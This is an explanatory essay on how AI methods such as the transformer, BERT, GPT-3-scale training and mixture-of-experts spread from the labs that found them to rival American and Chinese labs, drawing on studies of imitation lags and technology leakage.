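# How algorithmic ideas spread between AI labs and countries

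## What is an algorithmic insight, and by what routes can it reach a rival?

Algorithmic ideas in artificial intelligence (AI) spread when methods for building and training AI models move from the laboratory that found them to other laboratories, at home and abroad. Nearly every current chatbot uses the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and AI companies have since adopted many later methods from one another, some published and some not. A lab that adopts a rival's method avoids much of the cost of finding it. Research spending is so high that it is the main reason AI companies do not yet make a profit, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI.

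The spread of algorithmic insights matters internationally because Chinese labs work with much less hardware. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. American export controls restrict Chinese labs' access to chips, but the labs can still learn a method from a paper or from someone who knows it.

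### How labs build a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the lab runs an enormous amount of text through the network. The network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet useful. In post-training, the lab turns it into an assistant by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material: example answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and problems with checkable solutions, where the training program reinforces whatever approach led to a right answer.

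Before a lab commits to a main training run, it trains many smaller models to compare designs, data mixtures and settings. It repeats the promising comparisons with increasingly large models, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Epoch AI reports that most of the computing AI labs pay for goes into such experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on them than on final training runs.

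Compute is the amount of calculation labs use to train, test or run models. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, its 2020 language model, reports that training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴.

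An algorithmic insight is a finding about how to build or train a model that gives more capability for the same compute, or a new capability. It can concern the design of the network, the choice of data, the procedure that adjusts the weights, or any part of post-training. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab behind R1, has produced two well-known ones. Multi-head latent attention compresses the intermediate results a model must hold in memory while processing text. Group relative policy optimization reduces the compute needed for trial-and-error training by scoring each attempted answer against other attempts at the same problem, instead of using a second network to estimate how well an attempt should do, as the usual method did.

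Researchers express the size of such a gain as a compute multiplier, the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed for a given result. Suppose a lab needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that answers 70 per cent of the questions in a test. If a change to the training procedure lets it reach the same score with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the change has a multiplier of 2. The lab can train the same quality of model with half the compute, or use the full 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁴ under the old procedure. If a second change has a multiplier of 1.5 and the two do not interfere, their combined multiplier is 3.

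The multiplier holds only for a particular test and model size. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, including the transformer, bring larger gains as training compute grows. A small lab and a large one can therefore measure different multipliers for the same idea. The multiplier stops being a useful measure when an insight opens up a capability that no affordable amount of compute had produced before.

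### What else can pass between labs

Besides an insight, a rival might obtain a model's weights, training data or code. The weights are a file of numbers. Anyone with a copy can run the model, but the file does not include an account of how the lab arrived at those numbers. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download this file. Training data and code are also files, and a lab can release, sell or lose them separately.

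Know-how is harder to copy. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, a study of how engineers in competing firms help one another, Eric von Hippel (1988) defines it as the practical skill that lets someone do a job smoothly. He says it is held in the minds of a firm's engineers, because much of it is too specialised to publish. The economist Edwin Mansfield found evidence of this difficulty in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For about one in seven of the new products he and his colleagues studied, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. In a substantial share of those cases, the reason was the innovator's technical edge, which often came from long experience that no patent disclosed.

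*What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) separates these things for AI with a thought experiment. Jordan Schneider asked his guests, the podcast hosts Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, what a state would gain if it stole the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 and read the company's email for a few months. Wang answered that the weights need matching code, which a thief can only sometimes reconstruct from them. The thief would also need skill in managing very large clusters of chips, some of it perhaps specific to the data centre that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. Fanelli added that the thief would have a model whose training had ended two years earlier. These are only the opinions of two well-connected observers, but they fit what Mansfield found among manufacturers.

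### Four grades of information

How much a follower (a lab that adopts or reconstructs a method after another has shown it to work) gains from somebody else's insight depends on how much of it arrives. It helps to distinguish four grades, from the least to the most:

1. The existence proof is the bare knowledge that something works. A company announces a model that solves olympiad problems and keeps quiet about the method.
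2. The direction is roughly which approach the lab took, for instance that its model is a mixture-of-experts, a network that sends each piece of text through only a few of its many parts.
3. The recipe is the design, the training procedure and the main settings, in enough detail for a competent team to try them.
4. The working detail is whatever makes the recipe succeed at full scale: which settings fail in a large model, how to clean the data, what to do when some of several thousand chips break down in the middle of a run. Much of this is tacit know-how.

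Even an existence proof, the bare knowledge that something can be done, can help a rival a lot. Epoch AI compares it to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister first ran it in 1954. After one lab's breakthrough, others realise that it is possible and work hard on it. Epoch AI's examples are OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which several labs followed within months, and AlphaFold 2, the program from Google's DeepMind lab that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But in neither case did rivals have only an existence proof. The academic team, for example, also had some limited public information about AlphaFold 2, which gave it a direction.

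Schneider then asked his guests whether knowing which direction to pursue is most of what a lab needs. Fanelli thought know-how still mattered a lot. He argued that a team has to get a model running before it can learn much about it, and that this takes systems engineers and hardware specialists as well as people who understand the algorithm.

### The routes

A published paper usually contains the recipe, and released code adds some of the working detail, but the lab decides how much to include. Wang observed in early 2024 that DeepMind still published many papers while holding back the models, and that Anthropic published research on how neural networks work internally but nothing on how it had built Claude.

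Rumours and leaks mostly reveal the direction of a lab's research, and occasionally a few figures. When asked how unpublished work gets out, Wang cited San Francisco parties, where former classmates and colleagues talk.

Job moves and informal technical exchange can spread the recipe and part of the working detail, because they put someone who has done the work in contact with people who have not. California does not enforce most agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor. As Wang put it, an engineer who changes jobs there may not take the old employer's intellectual property but does take the knowledge.

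The best evidence on informal exchange comes from American steelmaking. Von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven minimills, firms that melt scrap in electric furnaces, and ten of them routinely traded know-how with other firms, sometimes direct rivals. (He had added the eleventh, Quanex, because others in the trade named it as an exception.) An engineer with a problem would telephone an acquaintance at another firm, who would share useful know-how but hold back anything vital to his own employer, and would expect a favour in return some day. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free. Sharing could also hurt a firm. One minimill had earned an extra 140 dollars a ton for several years from a shape that no other minimill could roll, until its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

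Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, measured how common this was. Of 294 middle managers in the same industry, 83 per cent had given technical information to a colleague in another steel firm at least once in the period he asked about. Only 2 per cent of those who had been asked for information had never given any. Schrader argues that most of this trade served the employers' interests, because a firm loses little by explaining something the other side could soon learn elsewhere or work out alone, and it can expect help in return. It is uncertain whether AI engineers judge the same kinds of information safe to share. A training method at a leading lab may be worth far more than one of Schrader's examples of safe information, a better way to lubricate the bearings of a rolling mill.

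A rival can learn from a lab's product without any contact with the lab's staff. In steel, von Hippel's interviewees thought it hard to keep secret anything visible on a plant tour, since suppliers and customers came through all the time. A chatbot reveals less, because users see only what it can do, how fast and at what price. That shows a rival that such performance is possible and perhaps hints at which direction to pursue. With an open-weight model, a rival can also inspect the network's design, which is part of the recipe, though the developer may still keep the data and training procedure private. A rival can also train its own model on the product's answers, which transfers some of the capability without the insight that produced it. Engineers loosely call this distillation, though the term strictly means training on the full set of probabilities behind each answer.

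In independent rediscovery, two labs arrive at the same method separately, each working out all four grades of information for itself. This can happen because research groups read the same older papers and face the same bottlenecks. To an outsider the result looks just like a leak, so two labs announcing the same method close together is weak evidence that one learned from the other.

### Four dates, and a yardstick from older industries

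The lag between two labs is the time from one lab's result to a follower's equivalent, and its length depends heavily on which events mark the start and end. Internal discovery is when a lab first has the method working in-house. Public disclosure is when the lab or someone else reveals it. The first outside replication is when another group first gets a comparable result with the same method. Production use is when a follower offers its customers a model built with it.

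GPT-4 shows how much the choice of dates can change the measured lag. Its training ended in August 2022, according to Wang, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. A rival that released an equal model in March 2024 would have been 12 months behind by the release date and 19 months behind by the end of training. The insights inside GPT-4 were older still, but outsiders seldom learn when a lab first had them. The end date matters too, because replication can come well before production. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need a new training run, for which Epoch AI allows about three months.

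Mansfield's 1985 survey of other industries, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, was by his account the first systematic study of the subject. He obtained data from 100 American firms on how soon rivals learned two kinds of information. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, on average, and they generally learned its detailed nature and operation within about a year. The decision corresponds roughly to a direction, and the detailed nature and operation to something close to a recipe. The detail leaked at least as fast as the decision, but its delay is measured from a later point, after the firm has developed the product or process. By then competitors may be able to buy the product and take it apart.

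A firm that knows how a rival's product works still needs time and money to bring a competing one to market. Mansfield and his colleagues studied the cost of imitating 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, an imitator needed about 65 per cent of the innovator's cost and 70 per cent of its time, counted from the start of applied research to commercial introduction. For the 14 products that no one had yet imitated, the figures are the innovating firms' own estimates. The times varied widely, and for about half of the products the imitator needed either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator. Patents were a modest obstacle. They raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 per cent, and competitors had copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years.

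Mansfield also noticed that firms and countries that spend heavily on research and development tend to be quick to adopt technology that others have developed. He concluded that, besides producing inventions, research enables a firm to judge, adapt and improve what its rivals have found.

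## How did the transformer, BERT and GPT-3 reach rival and Chinese labs?

In the industries Mansfield surveyed, rivals needed up to about a year to learn how a new product worked. Between 2017 and 2019, leading AI labs usually published a paper explaining a new method on the day they announced it, often with working code, so how fast an idea spread depended on who noticed it and who could afford to try it. OpenAI departed from this practice in 2020 with GPT-3, which it described in detail but did not release.

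### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced the transformer as a network for machine translation. Most translation systems at the time used recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a running summary after each. Because they cannot process a token until they have finished the previous one, they waste much of the power of graphics chips (GPUs), which can do thousands of calculations at once.

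The transformer drops the running summary and relies on attention, a calculation that lets each token draw information directly from every other token. The network first turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information is relevant to the token, the key encodes what information the token can supply, and the value is that information. To update one token, the network multiplies its query with the key of every token, which gives a relevance score for each. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. For all tokens together, the formula is:

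Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns scores into weights by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If one token's scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √dₖ, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √dₖ to keep the scores moderate, because they suspected that very large scores would push softmax into a range where training has almost no effect.

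During training, a computer can do this calculation for all tokens at once as a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do efficiently. The number of sequential steps stays the same however long the text is, whereas in a recurrent network it grows with every token. However, the number of pairs to score grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long has four times as many pairs.

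On a standard English-to-German test, the smaller of the two transformers in "Attention Is All You Need" beat the best earlier single model with about a sixth of the training compute (3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP against 2.0 × 10¹⁹), a compute multiplier of at least 6. The paper gave the layer sizes, the training schedule and the public dataset, and Google released code in the tensor2tensor library. Training the smaller model took 12 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, so a university group could repeat the experiment in 2017, although the transformer later turned out to give labs with large budgets an advantage.

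### BERT and the models that followed it

OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, a year after the transformer paper. GPT-1 combined Google's transformer with a method that other researchers had already tried on older designs, in which a network is pre-trained on unlabelled text and then adjusted as a whole for a particular task. Google responded in October with *BERT*. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) made the smaller of their two models the same size as GPT-1, at 110 million parameters, so that readers could compare it with GPT-1.

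The BERT paper mainly criticised GPT-1 for letting each token draw only on the tokens before it. In "she sat on the bank and watched the boats", the word "boats" shows that "bank" means a riverbank, but it comes later. A network that learns by predicting the next token cannot use later tokens, because it would see the answer. BERT therefore learns by filling gaps. From every 1,000 tokens, the training program picks 150 at random for the network to predict. It replaces about 120 of them with a special mask token and 15 with random tokens, and leaves 15 unchanged. If it masked all 150, the network would learn to make predictions only at mask tokens, which never appear when people later adapt the model to a task. BERT also learns to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original text.

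On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the smaller BERT averaged 79.6 against 75.1 for GPT-1, and a larger version with 340 million parameters reached 82.1. The smaller BERT had almost the same design as GPT-1, except that its attention covered the text both before and after each word, so a rival who read the paper could see which change to try first.

A competent lab could have rebuilt BERT from the paper, but the released code and weights saved it most of the work. Devlin and colleagues did not describe the transformer in full, because their version was almost identical to the one Google had already published. The code supplied details that a paper leaves open. The weights let users skip pre-training, the step that needed the most computing, so they only had to add one output layer and train the model briefly on their own task. Anyone could reproduce all the paper's results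 from the released weights in at most an hour on one of Google's cloud AI processors, or in a few hours on a GPU. Devlin and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning the larger model sometimes went wrong on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

The Chinese search company Baidu published its own version of BERT in April 2019, six months after the original. *ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's idea of learning from masked text but changed what is masked. BERT picks tokens at random, so it may hide only part of a name. The Chinese name for Shanghai has two characters, and if only the second is hidden, the network can easily guess it from the first. ERNIE hides whole names and phrases, which forces the network to use the rest of the sentence. Baidu's team reported the best results so far on five Chinese-language tasks.

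Hiding phrases may not have been entirely new. *Revisiting Pre-Trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing* (2020) compares it to N-gram masking, which hides several consecutive words. The BERT paper does not mention N-gram masking, but the name of a model that Google's team entered on a public leaderboard suggested that they had used it.

A second Chinese model of 2019, from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK, stayed closer to BERT, keeping its network and gap-filling task. Chinese versions of BERT treat each character as a token, and the team added whole-word masking, which hides all the characters of a word together. Baidu went further with ERNIE 2.0, which *A Survey of Text Representation Methods and Their Genealogy* (2022) describes as a training framework to which developers can add new tasks at any point.

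American researchers were changing BERT at the same time. XLNet avoided the mismatch that the mask token creates by training a network to predict tokens in many different orders. RoBERTa kept BERT's design but argued that Google had trained it far too little. It also chose new tokens to mask each time a text passed through the network.

| Date | Model | Developer | What it took over | What was new |
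|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | Google | Attention, as an addition to recurrent networks | Attention without recurrence |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | The transformer; pre-training and fine-tuning | The combination of the two |
| October 2018 | BERT (with code and weights) | Google | The transformer; GPT-1's size and general approach | Gap-filling with context from both sides |
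| April 2019 | ERNIE | Baidu | BERT's masking | Masking of whole names and phrases |
| 2019 | Chinese BERT with whole-word masking | Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK | BERT's network and task | Masking of all characters of a word |
| 2019 | XLNet | Carnegie Mellon University and Google | Pre-training with context from both sides | Prediction in varying order, without masks |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook and University of Washington | BERT's design | More training, with changing masks |

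OpenAI published its first GPT 12 months after the transformer paper, and Baidu published ERNIE six months after BERT. Baidu seems to have lost little time, since its researchers had to read the BERT paper, change the masking, train and test a model, and write up the results. But the publication dates do not show when OpenAI or Baidu began work.

### Who followed GPT-3

GPT-3 was much more expensive to copy. It had 175 billion parameters, over 500 times as many as the larger version of BERT. OpenAI's paper of May 2020 described the design, the training process and the main settings, but the company did not release the weights, the training code or the dataset. Outsiders could only use GPT-3 through an online service.

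The most detailed account of what happened next is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier researched mainly in 2022. It draws on about 500 hours of research and on interviews or correspondence with some 30 experts. A companion post, *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, explains how he chose his cases. He searched a database of AI systems for language models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, excluding mixture-of-experts models. He also used tips from experts and a list of recent Chinese models that two other researchers had compiled. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3 itself and two failed attempts to match it, PanGu-α from China and GPT-NeoX-20B from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. He surveyed the other models he found more briefly.

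DeepMind was the fastest to follow GPT-3. Cottier estimates that it finished training Gopher, a better model, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind did not publish anything about Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier also guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 about seven months before publishing it, which would put about 14 months between the ends of the two training runs.

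Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun to build larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 gave the effort an extra push inside the lab.

Chinese researchers also responded within months, at first with a much smaller model. About six months after GPT-3, a group from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released CPM, according to Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*. CPM had 2.6 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as GPT-3, and was trained on Chinese text, whereas GPT-3 was trained mostly on English. Several models of GPT-3's size followed. The last column of this table gives Cottier's rough judgement of each.

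| Announced | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | 207 | Worse |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 | Possibly as good |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 | Similar |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 | Probably as good |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind, United Kingdom | 280 | Better |
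| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, China | 260 | Probably as good |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google, United States | 540 | Better |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta, United States | 175 | Similar (later doubted) |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, China | 130 | Probably better |

PanGu-α's developers copied GPT-3's general direction and gave their model more parameters, but they trained it on only some 40 billion tokens, against 300 billion for GPT-3. Cottier estimates that they used only about a sixth of the compute. He could not tell why they trained it less, and considered a lack of time, a lack of money and a technical problem about equally likely.

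The evidence on the other Asian models is even weaker. For HyperCLOVA's largest version, Cottier had little more than a machine translation of Naver's press release. A public database listed its training compute as about 5 × 10²² FLOP, while his own calculations gave roughly ten times as much, and he was only 50 per cent confident that the model matched GPT-3. He rated Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan mainly by how much compute their developers seemed to have used. In every case, he was also comparing models that worked in different languages. The table supports the claim that Chinese and Korean companies could train models of this size within 12 to 19 months of OpenAI's paper, but it is weak evidence that their models were as good as GPT-3.

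Most of these developers wanted to outdo GPT-3 or to serve another language. Cottier knew of only two projects that had set out to replicate it, EleutherAI's and Meta's. He counted a replication as successful if the new model had the same design and scored within 2 per cent of the original. Meta's OPT-175B barely met that standard in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, with an average score over 14 tests about 2 per cent below GPT-3's. Critics then told Cottier that OPT-175B was noticeably worse at useful tasks, and he replied that he probably would not class it as a successful replication if he were starting again. A serious attempt at replication therefore took 23 months, but a true copy may have taken longer.

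### What held the followers back

Cottier ranks the cost of compute as the main obstacle. He estimates that the compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, cost $49 million in total, with a 90 per cent range of $15 million to $130 million. For a typical project of this kind, he estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. EleutherAI's experience supports this ranking. The group set out to replicate GPT-3, and a cloud company let it use chips for free, but it could not get enough of them and stopped at 20 billion parameters.

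His way of choosing cases makes this conclusion look somewhat stronger than it is. He counted a model as similar to GPT-3 only if it used at least 10²³ FLOP, so a group without millions of dollars of compute could hardly have made the list. A model that did the same job with less compute than that would not have counted. His finding that every developer of such a model was a well-funded AI company, or worked with one, is therefore partly a result of his definition.

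Cottier ranks engineering expertise second. At two bytes each, GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes, but the best AI chips of 2022 had only 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore had to split a model across many chips and keep them all busy, which is a different skill from designing the network. Cottier estimates that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. He thinks a leading lab might have replicated GPT-3 with a compute budget of about $2 million, while four people with that minimum experience would have needed about $10 million because they would have wasted more on failed runs and inefficient training.

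Cottier's evidence for this second place comes mostly from interviews, and the people he interviewed did not all agree. Sid Black, the main developer of GPT-NeoX-20B, thought there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that his team had the necessary skill and lacked only chips. Cottier found that too optimistic, since the team had never faced the problems of a full-size training run. He also admits that the comparison with salaries is weak evidence of how scarce such engineers were.

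The cost had fallen a great deal by the time Meta built OPT-175B, its version of GPT-3. It took about 6 million dollars of compute in total and a core team of 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3. That compute cost about an eighth of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3. Mansfield's imitators typically needed a much larger share of the original cost, although Mansfield counted all costs and not just compute. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Some of the rest came from methods and software that others had published in the meantime.

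Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but according to Cottier they had not fully grasped how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably language models improve with size. For them, GPT-3 was mainly proof that such a model could work. He guesses that it brought forward their work on larger models by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. This is one of his weaker estimates. He started from past trends in training compute, which predicted that a model like GPT-3 would arrive between two months and more than six years later than it did, depending on the trend. He then adjusted the result by intuition after hearing from a few researchers. One thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs ahead by about a year. Another, who had worked on language models at Google, had found it impressive engineering but unsurprising.

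Publicity about GPT-3 seems to have mattered as much as the paper's publication. OpenAI deliberately made the paper dull and published it without its usual blog post. Google searches for the model stayed very low for about six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users began to post examples of what it could do, including working software. Cottier ranks this attention as the main factor that sped up the labs that followed, ahead of donated compute and free software. He could not separate its effect from that of the paper itself or of what rival researchers had heard privately.

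### The diffusion cascade

Although OpenAI never released GPT-3, other labs, each deciding separately what to publish, together released more and more of what a follower needed. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of software, datasets, smaller models and details of methods speeds up the spread of a large model that nobody has released.

He considers software the most important of these pieces. OpenAI had neither released nor explained the programs it used to train GPT-3 across many chips. But in September 2019 the chip company Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, a tool for this purpose, along with a model based closely on OpenAI's earlier GPT-2. In April 2021 a further paper explained how to extend the method to thousands of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience, an international collaboration that trained a model called BLOOM, later used Megatron-LM. Black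 told Cottier that the tool was frustrating to work with but very fast.

The companion post *Publication decisions for large language models* reports that researchers at leading companies still had a strong incentive to publish details of the training process, and all the developers in the nine case studies did so. EleutherAI copied many of its settings from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for its own, which Cottier thinks saved about a month. He estimates that a full list of settings generally saves a replicator about 8 per cent of its compute, with a range of 1 to 20 per cent.

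Missing code delayed followers more, especially those with fewer resources. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks, because Meta had more engineers and money. He thinks nothing OpenAI published significantly affected Google and DeepMind except the basic insight that models like GPT-3 were worth building. These are his personal estimates of what would have happened otherwise, and he warns that many of his numbers could be wrong by a wide margin. But it is plausible that better-resourced labs were delayed less, since a lab that can write its own training software gains little from somebody else's.

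A group can also help others reproduce a model that it hasn't reproduced itself. EleutherAI never matched GPT-3, but it assembled and released the Pile, a large collection of training text, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B.

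## How did mixture-of-experts spread from Google to rival labs?

The models that Cottier compared with GPT-3 were all dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. Google had published an alternative, the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in January 2017, five months before the transformer. Each token in an MoE model passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so a lab can add parameters without a matching rise in compute. Chinese labs built their own versions within a year of Google's first very large one, and Microsoft and Meta soon followed. But dense models remained the usual choice for several more years.

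### How the design works

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters. An MoE model replaces some or all of them with sets of parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and adds a small router to each set. As Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer explain in *Switch Transformers* (2021), the calculation for one token goes like this:

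1. The router multiplies x, the list of numbers that represents the token, by a table of trained weights. This gives one score per expert.
2. Softmax turns the scores into weights pᵢ(x) that add up to 1.
3. The program keeps the k experts with the highest weights and ignores the rest.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the program adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the result is:

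y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, only the first two experts run, and the output is 0.64 times the first result plus 0.24 times the second. Some versions rescale the two weights to add up to 1, which makes them 0.73 and 0.27.

Nobody assigns the experts their subjects. The training program adjusts them together with the router, and without a correction the router tends to settle on the same few. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, found that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the favoured experts get more training and the router then picks them even more often. Google's researchers therefore added a load-balancing loss, a penalty that the training program reduces along with the prediction error. The version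 in Switch Transformer is:

α · N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ, summed over all experts

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives that expert, and α is a small constant, here 0.01. With four perfectly balanced experts, N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ is 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to one expert with full weight, the value is 4.

Each expert can also process only a limited number of tokens at a time, called its capacity. In Switch Transformer, this is the number of tokens in the batch divided by the number of experts, times a capacity factor. With 8,000 tokens, eight experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 1,250 tokens. If the router sends 1,400 to one of them, 150 skip the experts and move on to the next layer unchanged. A higher factor prevents this, but it wastes compute and memory on unused slots in experts that receive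 fewer tokens.

Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, shows how much computation a mixture-of-experts model can save. It has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token, so each token uses only 12.9 billion of the model's 46.7 billion parameters. Every token uses about 1.6 billion shared parameters, mostly in attention, and each expert has about 5.6 billion across all layers. Processing a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter used, one multiplication and one addition. Mixtral needs about 26 billion FLOP per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 93 billion.

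All 46.7 billion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At two bytes each, they take up 93 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte chip. A dense model with 12.9 billion parameters would need only 26 gigabytes.

### Google's three papers

The basic idea of mixture-of-experts is much older than the transformer. Shazeer and colleagues trace it to work from 1991, in which the mixture was the whole model. In their 2017 version, it was one layer inside a larger network, with up to thousands of experts, but only a handful ran for each input. They placed it between the layers of a recurrent network, the type that the transformer was about to replace. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters. On a standard language-modelling test, the least compute-intensive of their three high-capacity models slightly beat the best published result after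 the same number of passes through the data, using 6 per cent as much compute per token.

Google took its next large step in June 2020 with *GShard*, in which Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues put the experts into a transformer. They replaced every second feed-forward network with a set of experts, sent each token to at most two of them, and trained a 600-billion-parameter model to translate 100 languages into English. Training took four days on 2,048 of Google's AI chips (TPUs), or 22 core-years. Their best dense model, with 2.3 billion parameters, took 235.5 core-years to train and translated less well.

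Switch Transformer followed in January 2021, with a simpler router. Noam Shazeer and colleagues had thought in 2017 that a router could learn only if it compared at least two experts for each token. Fedus and colleagues sent each token to one expert and found that this worked better for the same compute and time. One of their smaller models reached the quality of a comparable dense Google model, T5-Base, in a seventh of the training time. Their largest had 1.6 trillion parameters and reached a given quality four times as fast as T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion. Shazeer co-wrote all three papers and the transformer paper.

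### The Chinese versions of 2021

Google's papers described how to build mixture-of-experts models, but outsiders could not use the system Google trained them on. In *FastMoE*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2021) complained that the only platform able to train such models at scale depended on TPUs and Google's Mesh TensorFlow software, and was not open to the public. Most researchers elsewhere used GPUs and the PyTorch software library. The FastMoE team, from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the company Recurrent AI, therefore wrote a replacement and released it in March 2021, two months after the Switch Transformer paper.

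Most of their work went into speed. A GPU is efficient only when it processes many tokens at once, but an MoE layer scatters the tokens over many experts. If 4,096 tokens each go to four of 1,024 experts, an average expert receives only 16. The team found that a simple PyTorch version used less than 5 per cent of a GPU's peak performance. FastMoE sorts the tokens so that those for the same expert are together in memory, runs the experts in parallel and then restores the original order. In Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021), an interview with two of the developers, Jiaao He said batching was up to 47 times faster than handling tokens one by one.

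FastMoE also worked with Megatron-LM, the Nvidia tool that had helped labs follow GPT-3. Megatron-LM users could turn a dense model into an MoE with two lines of code. Tsinghua University has called FastMoE the first MoE framework to support PyTorch. This is a slight overstatement, because He and colleagues compared FastMoE with a PyTorch MoE implementation from 2019, although that one ran on only a single GPU.

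BAAI used FastMoE for Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters that it announced on 1 June 2021. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) presented it as breaking Switch Transformer's record of 1.6 trillion. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* called it ten times the size of GPT-3. These comparisons are misleading because an MoE uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to *GLM-130B*, by Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, Wu Dao 2.0 was a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters extended with 480 experts. GPT-3 was dense and probably used more than ten times as many parameters per token as Wu Dao 2.0.

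Alibaba adopted mixture-of-experts just as quickly, in separate work. In March, *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021) described a model for Chinese text and images that reached 100 billion parameters by adding 1,024 experts to a 327-million-parameter design. Like the FastMoE team, Alibaba's researchers could not use Google's software on their GPUs, so they built the model with the company's in-house framework. In May, *M6-T* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) described a model with more than a trillion parameters, built using 480 GPUs. Google had used 2,048 TPU cores for a model of that size.

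M6-T also added new findings and a new design. Its developers trained a model with and without a load-balancing loss and found that the balanced one predicted text slightly worse. Using two or four experts per token gave better results than using one, as Switch Transformer did, but picking them one after another slowed training. The developers therefore divided the experts into groups and gave each group its own router to choose one expert, which kept most of the speed.

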